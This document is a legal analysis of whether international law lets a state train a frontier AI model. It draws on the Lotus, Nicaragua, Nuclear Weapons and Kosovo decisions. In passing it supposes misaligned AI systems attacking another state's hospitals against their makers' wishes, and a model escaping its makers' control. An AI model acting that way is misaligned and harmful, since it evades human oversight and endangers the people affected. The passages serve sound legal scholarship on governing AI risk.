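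The words "or otherwise" leave room for a state to accept a limit without a treaty. *The Right to Development as a guideline for arms control* quotes an earlier paragraph of the same judgment, in which the Court said that a state's consent to the text of certain UN resolutions may be understood as accepting the rules they declare. A state that voted for a resolution declaring a limit on AI might therefore have accepted that limit. B should not rely too heavily on this, since Judge Ago, who supported the judgment as a whole, thought the Court too ready to treat resolutions as evidence of legal belief.

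A state can also bind itself by a promise. In 1974 the Court had held that France's public statements that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding. In Nicaragua's case it looked for a similar undertaking to hold free elections, "whether unilateral or synallagmatic" (one-sided or mutual), and found none. The test was whether the government had intended to bind itself legally. If A announced that it planned to slow its AI programme, B would have to show that the announcement was more than a statement of policy.

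### Nuclear treaties and Security Council demands

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known example of an accepted limit on weapons. It treats its parties unequally. In Article I, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states make them. In Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty does not limit them. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, under a clause that lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

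The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on the arsenals of its five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The later START agreements between Washington and Moscow limited and reduced the two largest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* cites START and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which states destroyed some of their existing warships, as precedents for dismantling AI data centres and chip plants. These agreements limited the level of armaments, and each applied only to the states that had accepted it.

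*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, draws on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each party would undertake not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in states outside the agreement. The first undertaking is the kind of limit that paragraph 269 allows for. The second would bind the parties but impose no duty on states outside the agreement. If A did not sign, the parties could put pressure on it, but the agreement would not make its training unlawful.

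UN Security Council decisions fit the Court's wording less easily. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a state arguably accepts in advance any limit the Council later imposes. After the Gulf War, Resolution 687 of 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq notified the Council of its acceptance, which was a condition of the formal ceasefire. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, Resolution 1718 required it to abandon its nuclear weapons and ballistic missile programme, but North Korea rejected the resolution at once.

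If North Korea accepted that limit at all, it did so by joining the United Nations in 1991. One can stretch the Court's phrase "or otherwise" to cover this, or say that the Court was describing custom and did not have the Council's powers in mind. Either way, a state cannot escape a binding Council decision by refusing to accept it.

The Council would not have to decide whether a model is an armament, because its power to impose measures depends on finding a threat to the peace. In Resolution 1737 of 2006, for example, it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs. The political obstacle is that the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, both have a veto, so the Council is unlikely to restrict either of them.

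### Is a frontier model an armament?

Bellal (2023), in *Implications of International Law for a Future Arms Trade Treaty*, reports that there is no internationally accepted definition of arms or of a weapon. She cites a definition the United States suggested privately, which covers devices with an "intended effect of injuring, damaging, destroying or disabling personnel or property". A general-purpose AI model would usually fall outside this definition, because its makers intend it to write, program and answer questions.

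A definition based on capability would cover more systems. Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponization as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or its "objective immediate capability" to do so, and they count the destruction of data and the disabling of infrastructure as harm. On their definition, a model that can generate zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, is a weaponized capability whatever its developer intended. Their definition offers the best argument for calling some frontier models armaments, because a model that can break into a power grid gives its owner something a military would otherwise have to build. However, they propose it as policy and do not present it as existing law.

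Military rivals may also come to treat AI projects like weapons programmes. *AI Sovereignty (2026)* suggests that data centres which train and run military AI could become targets, and recalls the Cold War powers' lists of airfields and missile silos. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* expects states to sabotage each other's AI projects, and compares this to Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's enrichment programme. But states also target railways and steelworks, which nobody calls armaments. The comparison with Iran also weakens the case for calling AI projects armaments, since enrichment is not itself a weapon, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves its parties free to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under inspection.

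The main argument against calling AI an armament is that the term would then cover too much. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, call AI inherently dual-use because people can turn many if not most peaceful applications to harmful ends. If that were enough to make something an armament, a good part of civilian industry would qualify. Governments have also treated military systems and civilian AI separately in their diplomacy. Boulanin and colleagues note that the UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on military systems, while the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out the weaponization of civilian AI.

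The AI systems that most resemble weapons are also not usually frontier models. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military deploys models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, regards it as an open question whether even the software integral to an autonomous weapon counts among the "parts and components" that the Arms Trade Treaty regulates. He adds that any answer must consider people who want to use such software peacefully. The treaty is even less likely to cover a commercial model that nobody has fitted to a weapon.

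Ownership also matters, because the Court spoke of the armaments of a sovereign state, and Congress had been complaining about Nicaragua's army. If a private company trains a model and rents it to hospitals and law firms, the model is not part of A's arsenal, even if A's generals could one day use it. It becomes more like an armament once A's forces start using it or A modifies it for attack. If the model were built to disable enemy networks and were under military command, it would probably meet both the American definition and Gupta and Reddie's.

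### What the answer changes

If the model is an armament, A can rely on paragraph 269 directly, at least against a claim that it has too many armaments. But a government with a large commercial AI industry has good reasons not to make this argument. A would have to accept that the law on weapons applies, including the duty to review new ones. If the Arms Trade Treaty covered the model, A, as a party, could not transfer it knowing that the recipient would use it to commit genocide or war crimes, and would have to assess the risks of other exports. In a war, an enemy could more easily justify attacking the data centre.

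If the model is not an armament, paragraph 269 applies only by analogy. The analogy is weaker than it looks, although A would argue that a state free to stockpile missiles must also be free to train a model that may never hurt anyone. States insist on consent to limits on their armaments largely because those armaments protect them from attack, a reason that does not usually apply to a commercial product. Civilian industries can also be subject to general duties about pollution and accidents that are unrelated to the size of an army.

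For a civilian model, A would do better to cite paragraph 258 of the same judgment. There the International Court of Justice treated domestic policy as a matter for each state alone, as long as it breaches none of that state's international obligations. Industrial policy fits that description well. But A's argument still fails if some obligation forbids the training, and if neither side can prove a rule, A's case rests on the Lotus presumption.

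### Weapons that stay under their owner's control

The Court could leave the size of Nicaragua's army to Nicaragua because other rules governed what the army did. If Nicaraguan troops attacked Honduras, the prohibition of force would apply to the government that had sent them. A stockpile can therefore be lawful even if using it would be unlawful, as long as a government has to decide to use it.

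An advanced AI system might cause harm without any state deciding to use force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that states could build misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, with potentially catastrophic results. If state A built such a system and it attacked state B's hospitals against A's wishes, it would be hard to say that A had used force against B. The law would then have left A free to build the system, but without the rule against using force that makes the freedom to arm tolerable.

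*Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle is about who must answer for using a weapon. It does not forbid a state from building a system that might escape its control, and it does not apply to civilian models.

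However, the law in 1986 already had to deal with weapons that could cause harm without anyone directing it. Pathogens leak from laboratories, and ammunition depots explode. The mines off Nicaragua injured people and damaged property without anyone choosing which ship to hit, although somebody had decided to lay them. The Court had no reason to consider these risks in paragraph 269, because the United States had complained about what Nicaragua's government might do with its army, not about the risk of an accident.

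B can therefore accept paragraph 269 and still have a case. The paragraph is about rules that limit a state's armaments, and a duty to prevent harm to other states is a different kind of rule, even if complying with it sometimes means building less. Customary law may let A store as many shells as it likes in a depot near the border, but A may still be responsible if an explosion there kills people on the other side.

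## What became of both statements when the Court considered nuclear weapons?

States have cited the Lotus presumption and the Nicaragua armaments statement together before the International Court of Justice in one case, which concerned a technology that could destroy civilisation. On 15 December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. Guillaume (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, traces the request to a campaign by an association of anti-nuclear lawyers, which wanted the Court to declare the weapons illegal. The Court replied in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice to the UN body that asked for it and binds no state.

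### The quarrel over the word "permitted"

Several states objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that a state may use nuclear weapons only if a treaty or custom authorises it. In their view, international law rests on sovereignty and consent, so their opponents had to show a prohibition. According to paragraph 21 of the opinion, they cited the Lotus passages on restrictions and discretion, and paragraph 269 of the Nicaragua judgment.

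Other states questioned whether the Lotus passages still had authority in modern law and whether they applied in such different circumstances. They also said that the Nicaragua statement concerned the possession of armaments and was irrelevant to their threat or use. The objection to the Nicaragua statement is sound, given the complaint that the Court was answering in 1986, but a state that confines paragraph 269 to possession more or less concedes that the paragraph covers possession.

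In paragraph 22 the Court avoided choosing between the two sides. The four nuclear-weapon states that appeared before it (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) either accepted or did not dispute that international law restricted their freedom to act, particularly humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war. The other states taking part agreed. The Court concluded that the argument about the word "permitted", and about who bore the burden of proof, was "without particular significance".

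This sensibly avoided a dispute about first principles, because if everyone agrees that a rule applies, it makes little difference who would have had to prove it. But the agreed rules might not settle every case, and the Court later found one situation that they did not settle. B could not count on a similar concession from A, which would probably deny from the outset that any general duty restricts the training of a model.

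### The search for a specific ban

The Court first decided which law to apply. The human right not to be killed arbitrarily still applies in wartime, but the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, which the Court could judge only case by case. The duty to respect the environment of other states was part of international law, but the Court did not think environmental treaties took away the right of self-defence. It therefore turned to the UN Charter's rules on force, the law of armed conflict and the treaties on nuclear weapons.

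The Charter does not mention particular weapons. A state acting in self-defence may use only necessary and proportionate force, and the Court did not think this requirement excluded nuclear weapons in every case.

The Court's starting point, in paragraph 52, was that no rule specifically authorised nuclear weapons and no rule made the legality of any weapon depend on authorisation. It said state practice shows that the illegality of certain weapons is "formulated in terms of prohibition". This gave the nuclear powers much of what they had wanted from Lotus, though the Court did not cite Lotus for it. The Court relied on what states had done about weapons, which is how Wani thinks one should establish the default in each field. A could use paragraph 52 if its model were a weapon, but not if it were civilian.

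The Court then looked for a prohibition in treaties. Some states argued that nuclear weapons fell under the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid poison in war, or the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on poisonous gases. The Court replied that states had understood these treaties to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. States had outlawed other weapons of mass destruction by separate treaties, for biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but years of negotiation had produced no such treaty for nuclear weapons.

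Many treaties did restrict nuclear weapons, for example by limiting who may acquire them or where states may station or test them. The Court thought that these treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one. Even the promises not to use the weapons had exceptions. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised in a protocol not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. The United Kingdom added that it would be free to reconsider if a party committed aggression with a nuclear power's support, and the United States made a similar statement. None of those parties objected.

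Opponents of nuclear weapons seemed to have a stronger argument from custom, because no state had used one in war since 1945. States that relied on deterrence answered that the circumstances that might justify using nuclear weapons had fortunately not arisen. These states had also always reserved the right to use them in self-defence. As in Lotus, abstention alone did not prove a prohibition, and the evidence in 1996 was even weaker because the abstaining states denied that they felt bound. The Court said governments were "profoundly divided" over what the restraint meant and could not find the necessary *opinio juris*.

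### Why the General Assembly's resolutions did not create a custom

The opponents also cited a long series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning with Resolution 1653 of 1961, which declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. They argued that the Assembly had applied the existing customary rules of war to a new weapon, and that votes against a resolution could not abolish those rules. They did not claim that the Assembly could make law.

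The Court accepted that a General Assembly resolution, although not binding, can be evidence of a custom or of *opinio juris*. Whether it is depends on its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it, and whether states regarded it as a statement of law. A series of resolutions can also show *opinio juris* gradually forming.

Several of the General Assembly's nuclear resolutions had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so they showed deep concern but no common belief that the weapons were illegal. The 1961 resolution also suggested that no specific rule existed, because it reached its conclusion by reasoning from general principles. The Court thought the Assembly could simply have cited a specific custom if one had already banned nuclear weapons.

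Each year the Assembly also asked states to conclude a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. The Court took this as a sign that a very large part of the international community wanted a ban. It referred to a "nascent *opinio juris*", but said that continuing strong support for deterrence was hampering the emergence of a customary ban.

Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, thought that the Assembly had been describing existing law. He pointed out that in 1946 it had called genocide a crime under international law in the same resolution that asked for a draft convention on genocide. A request for a treaty therefore does not show that the conduct was lawful beforehand. This is a good answer to inferring legality from the Assembly's yearly requests, but it does not resolve the problem of the negative votes.

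He agreed that opposition from the nuclear powers would have prevented a new prohibition from forming after 1945, but argued that opposition from other states would equally have prevented the loss of any prohibition that already existed. In his view, the law had therefore not changed since the nuclear age began, and the Court had to determine what the law was at that time.

His reasoning matters to B because the states with the leading AI companies are likely to oppose any new customary limit. If the Assembly voted every year that training above some capability level was unlawful, while those states voted against and kept training, B would have evidence of a developing legal belief but no rule under the Court's approach. Opposition in the nuclear case had a wider effect than the exemption for persistent objectors, because the opponents and their allies were numerous and important enough to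 keep the rule from forming for anyone.

### General rules, and the question the Court left open

Having found no specific ban on nuclear weapons, the Court asked whether general rules of humanitarian law made their use unlawful. These include rules against attacking civilians, using weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and causing combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and provides that, in cases no treaty covers, people remain under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". A state therefore cannot treat a gap in the treaties as permission in wartime.

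States had developed most of these rules before anyone built a nuclear weapon, and the treaty conferences of 1949 and 1974–1977 did not deal with nuclear weapons. The Court held that the rules applied anyway, because they cover all kinds of weapons, including future ones. It noted that no state had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were new. It also considered it imperative to take account of their unique characteristics, including destructive power that "cannot be contained in either space or time" and the capacity to harm future generations.

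The Court said that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law. The United Kingdom had argued that some uses might kill few civilians, such as firing a low-yield weapon at warships on the high seas. The Court answered that no state defending limited use had specified which circumstances would justify it, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court therefore could not endorse that view, but it also lacked enough information to conclude that every possible use would violate humanitarian law.

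The Court then added, on the other side, every state's right to survival and the long practice of deterrence. In paragraph 97 it concluded that it could not say definitively whether a state may use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is at stake.

### How the fourteen judges voted

The judges agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer the General Assembly, with Judge Oda voting against. They then voted on each of the six parts of the reply, which are set out in paragraph 105.

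| Part | What the Court concluded | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No treaty or custom contains a comprehensive and universal prohibition of their threat or use as such | 11 to 3 |
| C | A nuclear threat or use that violates the UN Charter's rules on force is unlawful | Unanimous |
| D | Any threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
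| E | Threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot conclude definitively about extreme self-defence | 7 to 7, with the President's casting vote in favour |
| F | States must pursue in good faith, and conclude, negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

As in Lotus, the President's casting vote decided part E, and in both cases the tie makes the judges look more divided than they were. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* calls the narrow majority on part E misleading, because three of the dissenters wanted a stricter prohibition. Together with the seven judges in favour, at least ten of the fourteen thought the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful. Guillaume voted against part E because he wanted the Court to recognise deterrence expressly, but he too thought the law of armed conflict allows nuclear weapons only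 in certain extreme cases.

The judges who voted for part E did not all read it the same way. Ranjeva (*Separate Opinion of Judge Ranjeva*, 1996) understood it to confirm that nuclear weapons are illegal in principle, but worried that its second half might blur this. Fleischhauer (*Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, 1996) voted for every part but called the conclusions incomplete and vague, which he attributed to the dilemma facing anyone who has to judge the matter. Schwebel, who dissented (*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*), saw a "titanic tension" between fifty years of state practice, which gave some support to the legality of nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, and older humanitarian legal principles, which governed all weapons.

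Part F rests on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the parties undertake to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. The Court held that states must achieve disarmament by negotiating in good faith, and not only take part in talks. In its reasoning it mentioned the 182 states that were then parties, but the wording of part F is not limited to them. Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, argued that the duty had become customary law and that every state owed it to all the others.

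If he was right, the Nicaragua armaments statement needs a qualification, because a state that never joined the treaty would have a duty to negotiate away some of its weapons. The Court has not settled the point. In 2016 it dismissed the Marshall Islands' claims against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan over the duty, because it found no legal dispute between the parties. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* re-examines the UN resolutions on nuclear weapons as evidence of *opinio juris*. B has no equivalent of Article VI, because no treaty between A and B mentions AI.

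### What the judges made of the presumption

The Lotus presumption would matter most for the question left open in part E. Under the presumption, using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence is lawful if nobody can show a rule against it. The Court did not draw this conclusion, and its judges disagreed about whether it followed.

Guillaume thought it did. In his view, part E meant that the law gave states no guidance in such a case, and where the law is silent "States remain free to act as they intend". He derived this from the consent of states, quoting both Lotus and paragraph 269 of the Nicaragua judgment. As evidence from practice, he noted that the treaties on particular weapons are all worded as prohibitions. He also cited the Tokyo District Court, which said in 1963 that using a new weapon is legal as long as international law does not prohibit it.

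The Tokyo judgment helps Guillaume less than it seems to because, as Shahabuddeen noted, that court was satisfied that international law did prohibit the atomic bombings of 1945. A greater difficulty is that the Court in 1996 never said that the law contained no rule on the question. It said that it could not reach a definitive conclusion, given the state of the law and "the elements of fact at its disposal". Being unsure whether every nuclear strike would break a rule is different from finding that there is no rule. Guillaume's separate argument, that no legal system can deprive its subjects of the right to defend their own existence, avoids this difficulty, but it concerns survival and would not help a state that merely wants to build something.

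Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried part E, denied that it left open the possibility of legality. He expected people to "resurrect" Lotus and said that it was "of very limited application" here. He regarded it as a product of a time when states had few common institutions and the law did little more than keep them apart. Since then, states had created many international organisations and accepted peremptory norms and obligations owed to all other states. In his account, the Permanent Court had authorised the conduct in Lotus because it found no reason to prohibit it, whereas the Court in 1996 gave neither an authorisation nor a prohibition.

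That is a fair description of part E. But Bedjaoui also said the Court had asserted that what international law does not expressly prohibit "is not therefore authorized". The opinion contains no such statement, and paragraph 52 is closer to the opposite view where weapons are concerned. His declaration is good evidence that a judge could support part E without accepting the presumption, but it does not show that the Court rejected the presumption.

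Shahabuddeen thought the Court should have answered the question, because either default rule gives an answer when the law is silent. If states may do whatever no rule prohibits, they may use the weapons, and if they need authorisation, they may not. He rejected the idea of a *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no clear answer. Koroma, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, also thought a court of law should be able to decide the matter.

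Shahabuddeen described four ways in which the Court could have ruled against nuclear weapons despite Lotus. Three of them accept the presumption. On the first, the Charter forbids a use of force that could extinguish mankind, because it would necessarily destroy neutral states, which self-defence cannot justify. On the second, the Charter assumes that mankind and civilisation will continue, and so prohibits acts that would defeat this assumption. On the third, no prohibition is needed because no state could have had a right to use such force in the first place. He based this on Lotus itself, which describes states as "co-existing independent communities", and reasoned that the freedom of one such community cannot include ending all of them.

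The fourth, which Shahabuddeen developed at most length, distinguishes Lotus from the nuclear case. He reasoned that the judges of 1927 were dealing with a collision at sea, and the society of states would have survived either decision. They would hardly have spoken without qualification if they had considered that a minority of states might destroy the planet. He held that a state needs authorisation for acts of that kind. He read the Nicaragua statement in a similarly limited way, as a remark about possessing armaments whose use had raised no issue of legality. He left open whether the presumption was wrong in general.

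He also quoted a Red Cross letter written in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, by Max Huber, whose casting vote had decided Lotus. Huber warned that if war denied the value and dignity of the human person, it would lead irresistibly to destruction without limit.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* argues that the presumption hardly arose, because the law already forbade nuclear weapons in all circumstances. Weeramantry relied on humanitarian principles and on the same treaties about poison and gas that the Court had found inapplicable. He thought part C had laid to rest the argument that whatever is not expressly prohibited is permitted. This overstates part C, which only confirms that the Charter limits the use of force. Guillaume fully endorsed part C and still relied on the presumption.

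### Building AI and using nuclear weapons

The General Assembly had asked only about the threat and use of nuclear weapons, so the Court did not rule on whether states may build or own them. Judge Weeramantry, who went as far as any judge in condemning the weapons, expressly set aside their possession, proliferation, assembling and testing. The Court came closest to the subject in answering some states' argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat of force. It said that possession may suggest a readiness to use them, but that a threat to use them is unlawful only if the use itself would be unlawful.

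B therefore cannot cite the opinion as authority that building a dangerous technology is unlawful, and A cannot cite it as approval. The Court reported the Nicaragua statement as one side's argument and neither confirmed nor rejected it.

The Court's method is more useful to B than its conclusions. A might show that no treaty or custom mentions frontier AI, which would put it in the same position as the nuclear powers after part B of the Court's answer. B could still ask whether older and more general rules apply, and A could not answer merely that AI is new. But the Court relied mostly on humanitarian law in 1996, and that law mainly governs the conduct of war. If a company trains a commercial model in peacetime, B would need a general rule about what states allow on their territory.

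If Shahabuddeen's argument applied to training, B would not need such a rule. He required only that every use of nuclear weapons carry a sufficient risk of ending civilisation, not proof that every use would do so. If B could show that a training run itself carried a risk of that kind, for example because the system might escape its makers' control, B could argue that Lotus gives A no right to proceed and that A needs authorisation.

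B would be relying on one judge's dissent, and on reasoning that he applied only to the use of nuclear weapons. His test was whether the international community considered that a weapon could annihilate mankind. As evidence, he could quote a document that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1978, which said that nuclear arsenals threatened mankind with "self-extinction", and treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged that nuclear war would be devastating for all mankind. B would need similar statements from governments, preferably including A's, because scientists' warnings alone would not meet the test.

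## If nothing forbids an act, is the act lawful?

Shahabuddeen looked for limits on the Lotus presumption because, without any, a state could defend almost anything by saying that no rule forbade it. State A would say this about training its model. The defence can mean four different things:

- Training the model breaches no rule that binds A.
- A is free to train the model.
- A has a right to train the model, and other states must respect it.
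- If B accuses A of breaking the law, B must prove the rule.

Lawyers often treat these claims as the same, so a government that has shown only that it breached no rule ends up claiming a right. If nothing prohibits an act, the act breaches no rule, but it does not follow that the government has a right to do it. Scholars disagree about how far the absence of a prohibition supports the other two claims.

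### Breach, freedom, right and burden of proof

A needs no presumption for the claim about breach. A state commits a wrongful act only if it breaches an obligation, so if none of A's obligations covers the training, the training is not wrongful. But an obligation can cover the training without mentioning AI. Suppose A has promised B by treaty to take only a certain amount of water from a river they share. No rule forbids data centres, but A breaks the treaty if it takes more than that amount to cool one.

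Serdy (2026) calls it absurd to think that if nothing forbids an act, a state that commits it cannot be responsible for breaching some other obligation in the process. He thinks people make this mistake because the result usually looks the same whether a rule permits the act or no rule forbids it.

The claim that A is free goes further, because it assumes the law has settled the matter in A's favour. Peters (2011), in *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?*, points out that a state may be "allowed" to act for two different reasons. International law may contain a residual rule that leaves states free to do whatever no other rule forbids, or it may have a gap. A judge would have to apply a residual rule but might try to fill a gap, for instance from general principles of law, and A could then lose. Nyholm complained in 1927 that the majority had mistaken a gap for a rule.

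A right is stronger than a freedom because it puts a duty on someone else. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea, so the coastal state must not hamper their passage. By contrast, state A is free to recruit the world's best engineers, but state B breaches no duty by offering them more money. If A is merely free to train a model, B breaches no duty by declining to help.

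A does have rights that protect the training indirectly. B may not bomb the data centre or send agents to disable it, because B must respect A's territory. The same duty would protect an empty warehouse, so it does not show that A has a right to train models.

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If B fails to prove a customary prohibition, A wins, but the court has not necessarily found that no such custom exists. It is also unclear how far a state bears this burden. In the Fisheries Jurisdiction cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice said that it could not make any party prove the rules of international law, because the Court has to know them. It repeated this in the Nicaragua judgment.

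In the Asylum case, however, the Court said that a state relying on a regional custom must prove it, and Colombia, which was claiming a permission, failed to do so. If the same approach applied to general custom, A would have to prove any customary right to train models that it claimed, so A would be wise to claim only that it has breached nothing.

### What the Court decided about Kosovo

In 2010 the Court had to distinguish two of these claims. Kosovo was a Serbian province that the United Nations had administered since 1999, and on 17 February 2008 its leaders declared independence. On Serbia's proposal, the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". Forty states took part in the proceedings, along with Kosovo (Christakis 2011, *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*).

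The Court replied in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), another advisory opinion. In paragraph 56 it said that the answer depended on whether international law prohibited the declaration. It contrasted this with the question the Supreme Court of Canada answered in 1998, whether international law gave Quebec's government a *right* to secede. Nobody had asked the International Court of Justice about a right, so it did not decide whether Kosovo had one. It added that an act may violate no rule "without necessarily constituting the exercise of a right".

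The Court then looked for a prohibition and found none in state practice. The Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations of independence, such as that of Northern Cyprus, but it did so because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave breaches of international law. In the Court's view, the principle of territorial integrity applied only between states. Resolution 1244, under which the United Nations ran Kosovo, did not settle the territory's final status or bind the people who had made the declaration. By ten votes to four, the Court concluded that the declaration had not violated international law.

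Peters notes that the Court said the declaration would be in accordance with international law if nothing prohibited it, but concluded only that the declaration "did not violate" the law. She detects some disapproval in the negative wording. If she is right, the Court suggested a distinction between the two expressions while reasoning as if there were none.

The opinion is good authority that A need not produce a permissive rule when the question is only whether its training violates international law. It is equally good authority that a favourable answer does not prove A has a right to train.

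### Simma's objections

Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but disliked its method. In *Declaration of Judge Simma*, he traces paragraph 56 to the Lotus judgment and calls the approach an "old, tired view of international law" that defers too much to the consent of states.

Simma's narrower objection is that the General Assembly had asked neutrally whether the declaration accorded with the law, and he thought a proper answer would have covered permissive rules as well as prohibitions. Several participants, including those who had made the declaration, had relied on self-determination and on "remedial secession", an alleged right of a severely oppressed people to leave the state that oppresses it. The Court did not consider whether they were correct. Simma points out that even a clearly recognised right to declare independence would not have changed its answer.

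That criticism is fair in saying that the Court answered too little. It is less fair in saying that the Court confused non-prohibition with permission, because in paragraph 56 the Court distinguishes exercising a right from merely not violating the law.

The wider objection is that the Court allowed only two possibilities, prohibited and not prohibited. In Simma's view, an act that the law does not prohibit may be anything from "tolerated" through "permissible" to "desirable". A tolerated act is "not illegal" but not necessarily "legal".

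These degrees make no difference to state responsibility, since a state that does something barely tolerated breaches no more obligations than one that does something admirable. But they might affect how a tribunal reads a doubtful obligation. Suppose B argued that a vague promise to cooperate on public safety obliged A to pause its training. A tribunal that thought the law merely tolerated such projects might be more willing to agree than one that thought the law encouraged them.

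Peters takes up the idea and suggests that international law may also contain recommendations and presumptions. She thinks it probably has a presumption against secession, because it favours stability. Christakis similarly argues that the Court should have said that the law disfavours secession. B would like to say the same of dangerous AI, but it would have to identify the principle or official statements from which it infers this, whereas the argument about secession draws on the established principle of territorial integrity.

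Simma also raises the possibility that international law is deliberately silent on some subjects because states have chosen not to regulate them. Peters doubts that this helps much. A national parliament debates its bills in public, so one can often find out why it left something out. States have no common legislature and often negotiate treaties behind closed doors, and she thinks that when they leave a subject unregulated, they mostly haven't decided anything about it.

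Even if the silence is deliberate, its legal effect depends on the default. Silence leaves secession prohibited if the default is the stability of existing states, and allowed if the default is freedom. The same problem arises with frontier AI. Rules that states wrote before anyone could build such models do not mention them, but this omission does not show what those states wanted.

### Did the Court apply Lotus to Kosovo?

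Simma calls the Court's reasoning in its 2010 Kosovo opinion a "straightforward application" of the Lotus principle. Peters disagrees. States that supported Kosovo cited Lotus, Serbia argued that it was irrelevant, and the Court did not mention it. She thinks Serbia was right, because Lotus presumes the freedom of *states*. Those who benefited from the lack of a prohibition were not a state when they acted, and the state concerned, Serbia, was worse off. She finds it strange to call the Court's reasoning an application of Lotus when it reversed the principle.

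She does concede that the Court may have relied implicitly on a reversed version of the principle. The UN-created institutions in Kosovo had only the powers that Resolution 1244 gave them, so nobody could presume they were free to do anything else. A presumption of freedom could apply to the people who declared independence only if they were acting as revolutionaries outside that framework, which is how the Court saw them. Christakis also holds that the Court did not apply the Lotus freedom principle.

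The General Assembly's wording offers a simpler explanation of paragraph 56. The Court thought it had to decide only whether the declaration violated the law, which requires no theory about the freedom of states. In 1927 the Permanent Court had also taken its approach from the wording of the special agreement, but it then added a general theory, which the later Court did not. So B can say that the opinion does not endorse the presumption, and A can say that it does not reject it. A can add that Peters's main objection would not apply to A, because A is a government and Lotus presumes the freedom of states.

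### Does the presumption close every gap?

On the most ambitious view, the presumption makes international law complete. Every dispute has an answer, because a state may act whenever a judge finds no prohibition. Guillaume reasoned this way in 1996 about using nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake.

Gerald Fitzmaurice, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, had attacked this kind of argument in 1974 with a *reductio ad absurdum* that Christakis quotes. If the argument were sound, a legal order with no substantive rules would be complete, because a tribunal could always decide in favour of the defendant. The completeness is therefore purely formal, since the rule would always produce a winner, however badly the rest of the law dealt with the problem. His objection does not show that the defendant ought to lose, because it would be odd to find that somebody had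 broken a rule in a system without any.

The alternative is a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), a finding that the court cannot say what the law is. Shahabuddeen rejected this kind of finding in 1996. Simma distinguishes it from deliberate silence, where the court knows what the law is and reports that it does not regulate the matter.

The best reason to prefer a *non liquet* is that a presumption of freedom can make an act lawful merely because the court is unsure. Judges may be unsure because state practice is contradictory, the facts are secret or the technology is new, and none of this is evidence that states agreed to leave one another free. Presuming freedom in such a case gives one side a legal victory that it can cite later, while admitting uncertainty leaves the question for states to settle by treaty.

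One objection to letting a court decline to decide is that states submit a dispute because they want a decision, and the court fails them if it doesn't give one. The International Law Commission's 1958 Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure say that a tribunal may not refuse to decide because the law is silent or obscure. This objection is much stronger in a lawsuit than in advisory proceedings. In a lawsuit, a claimant who has not shown a breach normally loses, so the court can dismiss the claim without deciding whether states are free to do whatever the law does not forbid. An advisory opinion has no claimant or defendant, and a court that does not know the answer can tell the General Assembly so. This may be why the usual example of a court declining to decide is the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

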